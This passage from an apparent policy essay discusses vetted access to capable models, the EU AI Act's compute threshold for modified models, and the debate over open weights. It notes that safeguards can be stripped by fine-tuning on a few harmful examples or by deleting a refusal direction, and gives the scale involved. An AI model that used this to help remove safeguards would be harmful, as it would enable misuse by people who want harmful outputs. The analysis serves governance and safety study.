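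Providers could give vetted users wider access. Companies that run their own models can check customers' identities, watch for misuse and close accounts. O'Brien and colleagues describe a version for filtered models in which the provider keeps sensitive knowledge in a separate database and lets the model consult it only for trusted users. This relies on filtered models' ability to use information in the prompt. It suits biology better than hacking, because a general skill like reading code can't be stored in a database. For security work, a provider could instead reserve its most capable model for people who can show that they maintain the software in question.

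Early access gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally capable model. If open-weight models follow within 6 to 12 months, defenders have about that long, and the repairs help only if users install them. Vetting also burdens legitimate users. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may find it harder to prove their credentials than a large security company would.

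### When a modified model has a new provider

Winfield concluded on Robohub that securing ethical robots would take regulation and legislation as well as engineering. Robots are machines, so people must be responsible for their behavior, whether or not the robots have explicit ethical rules. But he doubted that even strong governance would make it wise to put ethical decision-making into driverless cars.

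For language models, the European Union's AI Act puts the main duties on a model's provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The usual sign of such a change is

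*C(modification) > C(original) / 3*

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines substitute a third of a fixed amount, 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and 10²³ for others.

Safeguards can be removed with far less compute than this threshold. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so full fine-tuning reaches the threshold at about a third of the model's original training tokens. For the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, that would be nearly 2 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples of 500 tokens each, repeated five times, uses 25,000. Even the long attack in Deep Ignorance used only about one token for every 1,800 in the original training, which is 600 times too few to reach the threshold. Deleting a refusal direction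 requires no training.

The Commission chose this threshold because it is easy to calculate, spares companies that adapt models for ordinary purposes, and is designed with much larger future modifications in mind. Lowering it wouldn't help much, because a threshold low enough to cover 25,000 tokens of training would also cover nearly every harmless adaptation and would still miss a deleted direction. Computing power is a poor measure of this kind of change, so a regulator could instead compare the model's behavior before and after the modification, for example with a harmfulness score.

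The guidelines can also be read less mechanically. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge describes the test for a significant change as a case-by-case assessment, so the Commission might decide that removing safeguards changes a model's systemic risk enough to count as significant. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the one-third threshold as the specific case in which modifiers become providers. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

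When a modification falls below the threshold, it is unclear who must ensure that the modified model complies with the law. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, suggests that responsibility implicitly stays with the original provider. This is awkward for open weights because the provider can't see what others do with their copies, though it can foresee that some people will remove refusals. The Commission justifies its threshold partly by saying that original providers can't reasonably foresee the effects of very large modifications, which seems to imply that they should consider the effects of smaller ones. They could do this with a worst-case test like OpenAI's.

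*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce providers' duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and imposing fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. Extending these duties to everyone who removes safeguards would have limited effect on criminals, who are unlikely to file documentation, but it might have more effect on people who openly publish modified models. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight language models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

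### The case for and against restricting open weights

The first argument for restriction is that a release can't be undone. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators are already the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

But open weights also let independent researchers examine models. The experiments that found refusal directions and the weights behind harmful answers depended on this access. Casper and colleagues don't argue for ending open release, which they also credit with spreading power more widely.

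Gomes makes the strongest argument here for countries that can't train their own models. Only 30 countries host public cloud regions with GPUs, and the United States has about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance. People elsewhere can download an open-weight model, run a small version on ordinary hardware and adapt it to local needs. Gomes expects that if governments restrict such models without offering an alternative, users will depend more on foreign companies or turn to suppliers with less oversight.

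The evidence for this last prediction is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 percent of organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These cases show that people evade restrictions, but not that restricting weights would increase harm overall, since most people who switched suppliers would want help with ordinary work. For safety, it matters more whether the few who want a weapon could find an equally capable model elsewhere.

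The weakness that Gomes sees in closed models with fine-tuning services is a good reason to supervise those services more closely, but a weaker reason to release weights, because a company that notices an attack on its service can shut down the modified model.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what is already public. Withholding a model that is no more capable than existing open-weight ones prevents little harm and deprives many people of a useful tool. The case for withholding is stronger for the first open-weight model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, because a mistaken release would be permanent. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data eases this trade-off. A health ministry that adapts a model to a local language probably loses little if the model knows nothing about making viruses more contagious.

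Gomes would put controls into the chips that run models rather than restrict the weights. In one proposal, each chip would have a tamper-resistant enclosure and a processor that checks compliance with agreed rules. The first rule Gomes suggests is a signed record of every training run above a certain amount of computing. But removing refusals takes so little computing that it would probably fall below that threshold too, which is the gap Gomes criticizes in the European guidelines. Older chips without the controls would also remain in use for years. Gomes also suggests making companies liable for the modified models they deploy. That would apply regardless of the amount of computing used, but it would do little about someone who runs a model in private.
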